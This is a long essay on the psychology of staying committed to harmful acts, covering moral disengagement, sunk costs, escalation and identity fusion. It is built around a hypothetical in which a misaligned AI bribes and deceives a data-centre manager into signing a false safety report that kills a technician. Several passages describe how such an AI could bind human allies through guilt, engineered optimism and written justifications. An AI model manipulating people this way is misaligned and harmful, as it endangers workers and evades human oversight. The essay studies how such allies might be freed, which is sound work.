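Andy Martens and colleagues (2007) tested whether killing leads to more killing by asking participants to drop woodlice into what looked like a grinder, which left the woodlice unharmed. The experimenters first assigned each person a number to kill for practice, then let everyone continue at their own pace for a short time. People assigned more practice kills went on to kill more, chiefly when they saw some similarity between themselves and the woodlice. The researchers suggested that killing a creature somewhat like oneself is disturbing, and that further killing makes the first deaths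 seem acceptable.

Practice might also explain the effect, since someone who has used the grinder several times will be quicker. Martens and two colleagues reported in 2010 that the effect remained when they allowed for practice. The design improves on Milgram's by starting people from different points. It also poses a problem for dissonance theory, because participants were instructed to do the first killings, which should have given them an excuse. Another limitation is that the study used woodlice rather than people, and most participants had probably stepped on a woodlouse before.

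Rebecca Littman (2018) used surveys of former combatants in Uganda and Liberia. Those who reported having committed violence also reported identifying more strongly with their armed group. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that serious harm binds people to those for whom they did it. (Whether such identification can become a felt oneness with the group is a further question.)

Rebels in Uganda abducted many of their recruits, who therefore did not join out of admiration. But commanders may still have picked the more willing ones for killing, and long service could account for both the violence and the attachment. The survey also asked people about events years earlier, and a man who still feels warmly towards his old unit may find it easier to admit what he did there than one who has come to hate it. Any of these would produce the same correlation between violence and attachment.

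Identifying with a group also doesn't mean staying in it. The surveys covered only former combatants, so even those who had done the most harm had left, by escape, capture or the end of a war.

### Excuses that come before the act

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and that they do harm when they can switch off this self-condemnation. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways to do it, all of which Dana could use. She could say that the AI's project will save lives, call the false report "paperwork", or compare it with the far worse things that other companies do. She could hold the AI responsible because it gave the instruction, or point out that three other managers also signed something. She could avoid finding out whether anyone got hurt. She could think of technicians as interchangeable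 parts, or say that this one brought it on himself.

Several of these are also ways to reduce dissonance. Festinger was mainly interested in what people tell themselves after an act that troubles them, whereas Bandura's excuses can come before the act and make it possible, so that it never troubles them much. In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, participants supervised the decisions of groups of strangers and set the strength of the electric shocks the groups received. They gave stronger shocks to strangers whom they had heard an assistant describe beforehand as animal-like than to strangers described as perceptive and understanding.

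Dana's excuses belong to a lock only if she acquired them because she signed. If she already had them, they explain why she signed, and they would have kept her loyal whether she signed or not. A study of prison staff shows how hard it is to tell whether the excuses or the act came first. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) surveyed employees of three American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams used the most moral disengagement, guards with no part in executions used less, and the staff who comforted the families used the least. Taking part in executions may have changed the team members, or people who already thought that way may have been more willing to join.

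### When guilt drives people out

Harming others can also have the opposite effect. Clinicians who treat veterans speak of moral injury, which Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) described as the lasting damage that can follow when people do, fail to prevent, or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Sufferers continue to condemn the act and themselves rather than finding a way to approve of what happened.

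In studies of American veterans of Vietnam and then of Iraq, Shira Maguen and colleagues found that those who had killed reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after accounting for how much combat they had seen. Killing in war is lawful, others order it, and comrades approve of it. If excuses worked as well as Festinger's ratio implies, these veterans should have been among the people best protected from distress.

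Distress led some veterans to repudiate what they had taken part in. In early 1971, more than a hundred of them met in Detroit and testified publicly about atrocities they had committed or seen in Vietnam. They were not typical, and many had already left the forces. People can also carry on doing something that torments them, and research on moral injury offers little evidence on whether guilt made anyone leave earlier, because it mostly measures suffering after service.

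Whether she does may depend on the form her distress takes. June Tangney and other psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a particular act ("I did a terrible thing"), from shame, which concerns the whole person ("I am a terrible person"). In their studies, people who feel guilt tend to confess and try to repair the harm, while people who feel shame tend to hide, deny what they did and blame others. A recruiter trying to keep Dana would therefore benefit from telling her that no decent person will ever accept her after the technician's death. Someone who wants her back should talk about the report and not judge her character.

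Guilt can also help the misaligned AI. Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross (1969) had people deliver what they thought were electric shocks, then asked them to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. About three-quarters agreed, compared with a quarter of those who had only sounded a buzzer. The campaign had nothing to do with the victim, so the harm seems to have made people more willing to do good for whoever asked next. In Dana's case, the next request could come from an investigator, or from the AI if it makes the request sound benevolent.

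### Can an excuse open a way out?

If Dana holds on to her new beliefs because they justify what she did, a good excuse should weaken them. Someone who was well paid, forced or deceived has less to justify, and so less reason to convince herself that the cause is right. Telling Dana that she was deceived might let her give up the cause without condemning herself.

The evidence on payment comes mainly from the men who were paid $20 to lie in the 1959 study, and the large replication did not test money. Dana's bribe also differs from the $20, which explained the lie and was otherwise innocent. The bribe is itself part of the wrong, so although it gives her a reason for what she did in month 3, it also gives her something more to be ashamed of.

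The evidence on coercion is discouraging. Students who had to write changed their minds as much as students who could refuse, people who killed woodlice on instruction then killed more of their own accord, and soldiers under orders still felt guilty. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* is the main evidence on the other side, and it is correlational. None of the laboratory studies used real threats, so serious coercion might keep a person's opinions from changing. But an ally whom the AI threatened may still hold its ideas after the threat has gone.

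There is somewhat better evidence that people who were deceived about the consequences of an act feel less need to justify it. George Goethals, Joel Cooper and Anahita Naficy (1979) had Princeton students record speeches in favour of a plan to admit more new students, then told them that the recordings would go to people who could carry it out. Students who had known this beforehand became more favourable to the plan, as did those who had received a hint that others might be interested. Students who could not have foreseen it did not change their views. This suggests that people have little to justify when they could not have known the consequences, but that a hint is enough to make them feel responsible. This is again one small experiment from an unreliable literature, and the students learned the truth within minutes.

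The men paid $20 had their excuse when they lied, but in real cases the excuse comes later. If someone tries to win Dana back in month 10, she will have had four months to find reasons of her own, and may no longer feel any discomfort for an excuse to relieve. She may also dislike being told that she was a fool. If the excuse does relieve her guilt, it may weaken her wish to make amends, which investigators need if she is to help them find the AI's other allies.

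The excuse also has to be true of the act that troubles her. Dana was deceived about the rota, but she knew when she signed the report that it was false and that she was working for an AI. "You were deceived" does not excuse that, unless the AI had also lied to her about the danger, and she will probably notice. An honest approach would tell her what she could not have known in month 1 and leave her responsible for month 6. Having her affirm a value important to her might make this easier to hear. In experiments by Claude Steele and Thomas Liu (1983), people who had affirmed such a value changed their attitudes less after writing against their own views, presumably because they felt less need to prove that they were decent. Some groups had as few as six people, so this is only a reason to try the approach.

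The words best fit someone like Krook's fertiliser buyer, who never knew what his errand was for, but he has little to be released from. Dana was briefly in between in month 5, when she had just learned that her contact was an AI but had not yet signed the report. Everything she had done could still pass for favours and petty corruption. If a colleague had told her then that she had been deceived, it would have been largely true, and she would have had much less to explain away than she did later.

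## Sunk costs and escalating commitment

By month 10, Dana has given the AI most of a year, and a technician is dead. She could tell herself that she has come too far to stop, and that if she leaves now, it was all for nothing. People reason the same way about bad investments, and most research on this kind of thinking concerns money.

A sunk cost is a cost already paid that cannot be recovered. Suppose Dana has also put $20,000 of her savings into a company that the AI runs, and cannot get it back. The AI asks for another $5,000, from which she can expect a return of $3,000. Paying would bring her total loss to $22,000, while refusing would keep it at $20,000. Refusing would therefore leave her $2,000 better off, and it would still do so if she had already put in $200,000.

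Suppose someone has already lost a sum S, must pay C to continue and expects a return of R. Continuing leaves her with R − C − S, and stopping leaves her with −S. The difference is R − C, so S cancels out. Heath (1995) calls weighing only the costs and benefits still to come deciding "on the margin".

Past spending can still affect R. If the first $20,000 had paid for most of a building, another $5,000 might finish it, and spending that could be sensible. The mistake is to count S itself as a reason to go on.

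### Theatre tickets and an obsolete plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people make this mistake with their own money. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the normal $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples, then counted the tickets the others used. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

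Prices were assigned at random, so the gap cannot be explained by keener theatregoers choosing to pay more. But the groups had fewer than 20 people each, and the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in one direction. The $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as the $7 one, which is odd if people were responding to the amount they had spent.

Arkes and Blumer got a much larger effect with an imaginary case. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the funds to finish. Other students read that the company had spent nothing yet and could put its last $1 million into such a plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) would have done so.

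The first group, however, could complete a $10 million plane for $1 million, whereas the second would get only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore reran the second version with a $10 million plane. Again 10 of 60 students agreed, but this time they had to imagine paying the full $10 million. No group was offered the better plane for $1 million without having already spent money on it, so some of the gap may reflect a bargain rather than a sunk cost.

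Another of their scenarios gives even weaker evidence of a sunk cost effect. Of 61 students who imagined having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, 33 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. Nearly the same proportion of other students, 44 of 86, chose the $100 trip when they imagined winning their choice of the two trips for free.

The wider literature supports a sunk-cost effect of moderate size. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results and found that people with a large sunk cost were, on average, half a standard deviation more inclined to continue than people with little or none. The typical person with a large sunk cost was more inclined to continue than about 69% of the other group. Results varied widely. In a field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a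 water purifier did not use it more, and players in a computer treasure hunt mostly ignored what they had spent on reaching an island. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) describes an experiment with real stakes, in which people earned a lottery ticket by working and could then exchange it for one that was better in every respect. Of these people, 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of this effect came from people's tendency to overvalue what they already own.

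Roth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision, and time seems to affect them in opposite ways. When people decide whether to use something they have paid for, the payment influences them less as time passes, as it did in the theatre. When people decided whether to put more into an unfinished project, the sunk-cost effect was largest where a long time had passed. Dana is closer to the second case, so waiting for the effect to wear off would be a poor plan.

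### Why a loss invites another

Arkes and Blumer explained the effect partly with prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further loss of the same size hurts less than the one before. Someone who is already $10,000 down may hardly notice losing another $100, though it would have bothered them a great deal as a first loss.

A football fan must drive through a blizzard to see a game. Suppose that a loss of *x* units feels as bad as the square root of *x*. The drive is a loss of 16 units, which feels like −4, and the game is worth +4, so with a free ticket the fan doesn't care whether he goes. But suppose he paid 9 units for the ticket. If he stays at home, that loss feels like −3. If he goes, the ticket and the drive are a combined loss of 25 units, which feels like −5, but the game brings him back up to −1. So he goes, even though the ticket money is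 lost either way.

The other part of their explanation is that people hate to seem wasteful. They asked students to imagine having cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, but being hungry enough for only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes on the same idea, reproduced the results of two of three studies.

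### Staw's executives

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive deciding how to spend a company's research money. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, while others read that another executive had chosen. The students were then told that the chosen line had done either well or badly over the next five years, and they divided another $20 million between the two lines.

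Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that it had failed gave that line about $13 million on average. The other three groups, including students whose own choice had succeeded, gave the line chosen earlier less than $10 million. Staw concluded that the students responsible for a failure were trying to prove themselves right, which would make escalation a form of self-justification.

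Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, recreated the group expected to escalate most and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever line looked more promising. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the stricter methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and had lost money on it.

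The replication by Białek and colleagues left out one step that may matter. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. If writing the justification helped commit them to that choice, then responsibility alone binds people less than Staw thought. An AI could easily ask Dana to explain in her own words why the false report was necessary.

Selection is also a problem in laboratory studies, because a student who chooses a product line probably liked it better to begin with. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had not made the first choice, but happened to favour it, reinvested about as much as those who had. Once the researchers controlled for preference, responsibility had no additional effect. Making a choice may still have strengthened the preference for it,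 so choosing could still bind people, but the need to defend their own decision may not be why they continue.

Sunk costs explain only part of why people escalate. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues treated them as one cause among many, alongside other features of the project, the psychology of the person deciding, social pressure and the way an organisation works. A later review covered cases ranging from failing businesses to climbers on Everest, including an English hospital that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. Writing about that review, Sleesman singles out positivity as the factor that appeared in every case. Dana may therefore carry on more because she still expects the project to succeed than because of what she has lost, and the AI can encourage that expectation.

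### Side bets

Telling Dana to ignore the past is bad advice if she would lose something by leaving. In 1960 the sociologist Howard Becker described how people become committed through what he called side bets. For example, a man haggling over a house might bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The bet is separate from the sale, but going above $16,000 would now cost him an extra $5,000.

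Most side bets are less deliberate. Someone takes a job, and over the years acquires friends at the office, a reputation that counts for little elsewhere, and a pension he would lose by leaving. None of these seemed important at the time, but together they can make him turn down a better job, and he may be right to do so.

Dana could have acquired side bets in the same way. Perhaps the clean safety record won her a promotion, and she took on a larger mortgage because of it. She may have come to rely on the AI's payments, or have made friends among its other allies. If she defects, she stands to lose the job, the house, the payments and the friends, and she also risks prison and retaliation. Unlike the $20,000, these losses depend on whether she defects.

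Only side bets that grew out of her service count as locks, so a pension she earned before month 1 does not. Someone who counts a sunk cost needs to see the choice differently, while someone with a side bet needs another job, help with the mortgage or new friends.

Researchers have had trouble showing how strongly side bets bind people even to ordinary employers. George Ritzer and Harrison Trice tested Becker's idea on American personnel managers in 1969 and found little support for it. John Meyer and Natalie Allen argued in 1984 that the usual questionnaires had confused attachment to an employer with what a person would lose by leaving, even though people may stay in jobs they dislike because they need the income.

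### Whether a death can be redeemed

Some philosophers think that honouring past costs can be reasonable. Thomas Kelly (the Princeton philosopher, not the Kelly who re-examined the flood prophecy) argued in 2004 that what people do later can affect whether an earlier sacrifice achieved anything. For example, if soldiers die taking a hill, their deaths achieve something if their army holds it and wins the war because of it, but nothing if the army gives it up for no reason.

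People can care about that, and for someone who does, redeeming the sacrifice is a future benefit with value V. Continuing is then better than stopping by R − C + V. V does not cancel, because she gives it up if she stops.

Economists can object that this explains too much, since anyone who sits through a bad play could claim to value not wasting the ticket. A partial answer is to ask whether the person would stand by that value on reflection. Most people would be embarrassed to say they had sat through three hours of boredom to avoid wasting $15, but not to say they had finished a dead friend's work.

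Another defence of honouring sunk costs is that it builds a reputation for resolve, which can deter others from inflicting losses on a person or country to make them give up. This benefit also lies in the future, and it depends on who is watching. Dana acts in secret, so only the AI is likely to notice her persistence, and it would probably respond by asking her for more.

Kelly's argument does not support the thought that "if the cause fails, the technician died for nothing", although it looks like a claim about V. The soldiers on the hill were fighting for the army that later held it, but the technician never worked for the AI's project and gave nothing up for it, so its success could not complete anything he had begun. If he would have rejected the project, helping it to succeed would use his death for an end he opposed. He might well have wanted no other technician to die in the same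 way. If Dana owes him anything of the kind Kelly describes, she can meet that obligation by exposing the false report.

The argument could also justify almost any number of further victims. If one death is a reason to continue, a second death is another, and the case for continuing grows stronger as the project does more harm. A defender of redemption has to limit V according to the harm that continuing would do to other people, and then the next technician's life should outweigh V.

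Even if the reasoning is bad, it may still hold people in place.

### Whether guilt behaves like money

Arkes and Blumer mention that some people opposed ending the Vietnam War before victory because they thought it would waste the lives already lost. This was an illustration that they did not test. Their experiments were about tickets, dinners and research budgets.

Dana's case differs from these because somebody else suffered the loss. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people and found that they also stuck with a choice because of what someone else had already put into it. For example, a man may eat a cake he doesn't want because a friend went to great trouble to get it. A technician's death could therefore plausibly weigh on Dana's choice, even though she lost nothing herself. But Olivola's participants had not harmed the person who had spent the money or effort, and none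 of them risked harming anyone else by continuing.

If guilt followed the same curve as money, each further death would add less guilt, which would be dangerous. Using the square root again, if a death weighs 100 units, the first would feel like −10 and two together like −14.1, so the second would add only 4.1. Dana would then find it easier to sign a report that might kill someone than she did in month 6. But she could equally find it harder, because by month 10 she knows what a false report can do, whereas in month 6 she could tell herself that nobody would get hurt.

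Waste and guilt also give people different reasons to act. A person who has wasted money wants to get some value out of it. Guilt, as Tangney's studies suggest, also pushes people to confess and make amends, which is easier after stopping. The budget experiments cannot show whether guilt would make people continue or stop, because the students running an imaginary airline had no one to apologise to.

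An experiment could test this without anyone getting hurt. Participants might make a choice that costs a stranger real money, then decide whether to continue with a failing plan that could cost a second stranger the same amount. A control group would face the second decision after the first stranger had lost the money by chance. If the first group continued more often than the control group, guilt would have kept them committed to the plan, whereas if they stopped more often, guilt would have led them to quit. Until someone runs such a test, the moral version of the sunk-cost effect is only a reasonable guess.

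### What makes people stop

Knowing about the mistake does not seem to help much, so a lecture on sunk costs is unlikely to free Dana. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students who had just studied sunk costs in an economics course, and about a third chose the more expensive trip, the same share as among students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from economic training.

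In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation. They had people make a marketing decision, told them it was failing, and let them decide how much more to spend. People spent less on the failing choice if they had set a minimum result below which they would change course, if a poor outcome threatened them less, or if they expected others to judge how they decided rather than the outcome.

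The last of these methods has not replicated. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) kept as close to the original materials as they could but did not reproduce the original effects. They then tried a stronger version, and FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Deescalation strategies*. The other two methods remain untested.

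Clear bad news may work better. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people spend money on marketing a software product over several rounds. Those who got ambiguous results early on spent more when the product began to fail, while those who got clear results did not. Even a technician's death may be ambiguous to Dana, because she may not know that her report caused it and the AI has good reason to suggest other causes. A plain account of the accident from an independent investigator would leave her less room for doubt.

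The usual advice to companies is to bring in a new decision-maker, because a newcomer has no past choice to defend. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found in *Banking on Commitment* that banks escalated less on business loans when they monitored lenders more closely or transferred a loan to someone else. But some lenders avoided the intervention by refusing to downgrade a risky borrower, and then committed more to that borrower. Newcomers can also escalate. In the experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment*, people were more likely to continue a bad investment if they felt a connection to the person who had made it.

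Dana's employer should give the safety reports to another manager without waiting to find out what she thinks. That would prevent her from signing another false report, though it would not make her cooperate or change her mind. If managers at the data centre learn that they lose authority when they admit a problem, some will hide problems, as the lenders did.

Nobody else can decide for Dana whether to go to the police, but she could ask what a stranger would do who woke up tomorrow in her job, with her mortgage and her legal problems, but with no memory of having helped the AI. If the stranger would call a lawyer, Dana's past involvement is probably what is stopping her. If the stranger would also keep quiet, going to the police would do her real harm, and someone will have to reduce that harm before she can be expected to go. No one has tested this exercise on people who have committed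 serious crimes, but it costs nothing, and a lawyer or a friend could ask her the question.

Limits work best when people set them before they have anything to regret. Heath found that people who set a budget tend to stop when they reach it, sometimes even when continuing would be worthwhile. If Dana had decided in month 1 never to accept money from the contact, she might have kept to it. In month 10 it is too late for a limit that would have saved the technician, but she can still set one for the next request, such as calling a lawyer if the AI asks for another signature. She would do better to tell a friend about the limit, since she has already broken the rules she kept to herself. The friend should also know what she has done, because otherwise Dana could move the limit without anyone noticing.

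## Identity fusion with a cause, with comrades or with an AI

Dana may not want to be free of the AI, though a friend who helps her set limits assumes that she does. Some people feel so much at one with a group or a cause that leaving it would be like losing part of themselves, and they might stay even if they had nothing else to lose by leaving.

Psychologists call this feeling identity fusion. William Swann and Ángel Gómez began studying it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004, because existing research on group loyalty did not explain why anyone would die for a group. A fused person keeps a strong sense of being an individual, but the boundary between herself and the group feels porous, so she experiences the group's troubles as her own. People can also fuse with another person, a value or a cause.

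### Circles and statements

The older measure of fusion is a row of five pictures, each showing a small circle for the person and a large one for the group. The circles are apart in the first picture, and the small one is wholly inside the large one in the last. Researchers have usually counted people as fused only if they choose the last picture. The newer verbal scale asks how far people agree with seven statements, such as "I am one with my country", "I make my country strong" and "I am strong because of my country". Researchers can replace "country" with anything else.

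Ordinary group identification is the sense of belonging that makes people say "we" about a nation or a football club. In the classic theory, the personal self recedes when people act as group members, and they come to see themselves as interchangeable with the others. Fused people are thought to keep their personal selves when they act for the group. *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, a 2024 revision of identity fusion theory by Swann, Klein and Gómez, describes how party supporters reacted to the 2008 elections in Spain and the United States. Those who merely identified with their party enjoyed its victories and distanced themselves from its defeats, while those fused with it took the defeats personally too.

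Experiments support the same conclusion. In 2009 Swann, Gómez and colleagues gave people unexpectedly flattering feedback that clashed with how they saw themselves. Strongly fused participants became more willing to say they would fight and die for their group, while weakly fused participants did not. This suggests that strongly fused people's loyalty to the group is tied to how they see themselves.

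### Shared suffering and shared essence

Harvey Whitehouse, an anthropologist at Oxford, argues that people fuse when they go through something terrible together. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports a link between painful shared experience and fusion among military veterans, members of college fraternities and sororities, football fans, martial artists and twins. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* proposes that people think over what happened, conclude that it made them who they are, and come to see others who were there as sharing something essential with them.

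People can also perceive a shared essence without an ordeal. Identical twins are more fused with each other than fraternal twins are. In China, India, Spain and the United States, strongly fused people endorsed greater sacrifices for their country after researchers reminded them of the genes or values they shared with their compatriots. But those people were already fused, so the finding may show what makes fusion more powerful rather than what creates it.

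Swann and colleagues add a less dramatic cause of fusion, self-verification. People fuse with those who see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. In two experiments, making participants feel that their group knew them well increased their fusion with it.

Shared suffering may create a bond that later weakens. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 Spaniards in six waves. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with Spain was 2.31 in 2019, rose to 2.72 in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. Ukrainians' fusion with Ukraine rose in the first month of the full-scale war and had fallen by the eighth. Each wave had different respondents, so the surveys cannot show whether anyone who became strongly fused in the crisis stayed that way.

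### Misrata, 2011

The best-known field study took place during the Libyan revolution. Brian McQuinn, one of Whitehouse's colleagues, reached Misrata with an aid convoy in July 2011. As The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity* recounts, he and Whitehouse later persuaded the revolutionary leadership to let them survey 179 civilians who had joined four battalions, some as front-line fighters and others in support roles.

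*Brothers in arms* (Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues, 2014) found extraordinarily close bonds in these battalions. Gizmodo reports that when people had to choose the group they felt most connected to, 45% of the front-line fighters picked their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of the non-fighters. Facing enemy fire together may have produced the difference. But men who already felt closest to their battalion may have been the most likely to go to the front, and the study can't rule that out because it surveyed them only once, near the end of the war.

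Only 1% of those surveyed were fused with ordinary Libyans who had supported the revolution without joining a battalion. Whitehouse said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014) that fighters thought people who had not fought could never understand their experience, and that this led to distrust after the war. An ally of an AI might feel the same about colleagues and relatives who don't know what she has done, and they are the people most likely to help her leave.

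Dana has no battalion, so if fusion holds her, she must be fused with the AI or its cause. *Devoted actors* (Atran, Sheikh and Gomez, 2014), a reply to the Libyan study, points out that fighters also say they fight for something greater than their comrades. American soldiers in Vietnam dismissed democracy as a reason to fight, but admired the bravery of enemies who "believed in something". Gómez and colleagues later interviewed members of ISIS and of the forces fighting it, and asked them to choose between their most cherished group and their most cherished value. Those who chose the value expressed the strongest will to make sacrifices.

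### What 90 studies add up to

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 results from 90 studies, covering 36,880 people. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for the group was 0.50, which is several times stronger than the foot-in-the-door effect. If half of all people were willing to make some sacrifice, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that 75% of the more fused half were willing, against 25% of the less fused half.

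But the results varied widely, and chance accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. The correlation was 0.17 in the only British result and averaged 0.74 in three Italian ones. Age, sex, country, type of group and choice of scale explained little of the spread. Spain and the United States supplied 85 of the 106 results. Correcting for journals' preference for positive findings lowered the average only to 0.46, though such corrections are unreliable when results differ this much.

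A larger problem is that 87 of the results measured willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices for the group, nearly always by questionnaire, and a student in Madrid can say she would die for Spain without risking anything. Most studies also measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so a third factor could have raised both. Varmann and colleagues conclude that the average is probably inflated. Two of them, Gómez and Alexandra Vázquez, helped develop the theory, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against it.

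It is also unclear how much fusion differs from strong identification. Identification had a weaker average correlation with extreme support (0.37), but the gap disappeared in the unpublished studies. The most common identification questionnaire, which asks whether the group's successes feel like one's own, did about as well as the verbal fusion scale. Critics say the two scales measure the same thing. A prosecutor who wants Dana's evidence doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a strong bond would be an obstacle either way.

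A few studies tracked people's behavior over time. *Recent advances, misconceptions, untested assumptions, and future research agenda for identity fusion* (Gómez, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which students strongly fused with their university were more likely to still be enrolled up to a year later. That study does concern staying in or leaving a group, but dropping out of university has little in common with betraying a criminal cause. In another, patients at a Barcelona hospital who were fused with the gender they were transitioning to were more than twice as likely as other patients to have had irreversible surgery two years later. Fusion came before the surgery, but the fused patients may simply have been surer from the start that they wanted it.

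### Whether the crime or the fusion comes first

Fusion is a lock only if something Dana did for the AI increased it. It is not one if she was already fused and signed the false report for that reason. Swann and colleagues suggest that extreme acts do strengthen fusion, through the self-perception that Bem described, but they offer no data for this. *Fusing concept to theory*, a 2025 article on fusion and crime, describes an old dispute among criminologists over whether groups turn their members into offenders or offenders seek out others like themselves. Fusion theory favours the first view, but the article has no evidence that settles which comes first. The surveys of former rebels in Uganda and Liberia, which linked violence to identification with the armed group, could not settle it either.

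The same article proposes that public condemnation could drive a cycle in which someone treated as a criminal feels closer to the people who share her exclusion, and that closeness leads to further crime. In experiments that support part of this, researchers arranged for people to be left out because of their group membership. Those who were strongly fused with the group became more willing to fight for it and more determined to stay in it, even if its own members had excluded them. But none of these participants had committed a crime, and the exclusion strengthened a bond they already had.

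If Whitehouse is right about suffering, there is reason to doubt that the false report fused Dana with anyone. Soldiers under fire know that their comrades are living through the same thing. Dana signed the report alone, heard about the technician alone, and has no particular reason to think that the AI went through anything comparable. Terrible experiences can also isolate people. Swann and colleagues point to research that links combat with post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, and suspect that a disaster would weaken the bonds between neighbours if they looted each other's homes.

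A gang that makes its recruits commit a crime together could therefore plausibly fuse them with one another, while an AI that directs its helpers one at a time loses that advantage. It might try to compensate by telling Dana that it had taken a risk for her. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving gang recruits the fusion scale when they join and again after their first serious offence, and comparing them with recruits not yet asked to commit one.

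### How fusion weakens

In 2012 Swann, Gómez and others called fusion irrevocable. Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues (2015), in *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion*, softened this claim, saying that fused people tend to keep their position relative to others. They cite four samples, with more than 1,000 people in all, in which the scores of the most fused third were the most stable for up to 18 months. Even among strongly fused people, the correlation between earlier and later scores was only about 0.6, low enough that many individuals could still shift considerably.

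Swann, Klein and Gómez now say that "irrevocable" was too strong. Average fusion with Spain fell after a corruption scandal in the royal family and after a rich region twice tried to secede. But strongly fused Spaniards remained just as willing to fight for the country, so a drop in fusion doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is about to leave.

Fredman and colleagues proposed two ways to reverse fusion, which they call defusion. The family-like ties that hold a person to the group can be damaged or replaced. Both fit the story of Mosab Hassan Yousef, the son of a founder of Hamas. In an Israeli prison he saw Hamas leaders torture and kill fellow members whom they accused of collaborating, and he suspected the leaders of acting for their own ends. He later spent more and more time with a Christian Bible group, which gradually replaced Hamas in his life. The revised theory includes both routes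 and adds a third, removal, which is a long separation from the group.

Damaging the ties is the approach that has been tested most directly. In experiments published in 2019, Gómez and colleagues asked people to recall an experience that had made them question their relationship with their group. Their fusion fell at that moment, but their more lasting level of fusion did not. Who supplies the criticism may also matter. In a study by Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues, messages against ISIS from figures such as an imam or a defector increased support for the group among the people most at risk of radicalisation. On this evidence, an investigator should be wary of telling Dana that the AI betrayed her, and might do better to ask whether it has ever lied to her and let her answer.

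The evidence on separation is mixed and comes from tiny samples. Women imprisoned for jihadist offences seemed to become less fused with Islam and with other Muslims, while a study of men found no such change. A study in Sri Lanka measured extremism rather than fusion. It found that defeated Tamil Tigers who completed a rehabilitation programme held less extreme views than those who did not, but that those who kept in touch with old comrades held more extreme views. Solitude can give people time to brood on a cause, and Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, has said that solitary confinement left him more radical.

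The evidence that a new attachment can replace an old fusion comes mostly from life stories, such as those of people who left terrorism after starting a family. The Twinning Project, which pairs British prisons with professional football clubs, tries to give prisoners a new group to belong to, and its evaluators report better behaviour. *Fusing concept to theory* nevertheless concludes that nobody has yet shown how to undo an individual's fusion effectively.

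All of this concerns fusion with groups. A cause cannot torture its followers, and imprisonment does not separate them from it. Swann and colleagues suspect that fusion with ideas is harder to undo, and cite limited evidence that imprisoned jihadists remain more fused with their religion than with their fellow Muslims. An AI falls between a group and a cause, because Dana can lose contact with it and can catch it in a lie.

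### Missing a chatbot and being one with it

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users were distraught and protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' warning, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them protested again.

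Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests and found two main sources of anger. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to regard it as a companion. One user in the second group begged OpenAI not to "kill" it. Lai also found that users' lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective campaign.

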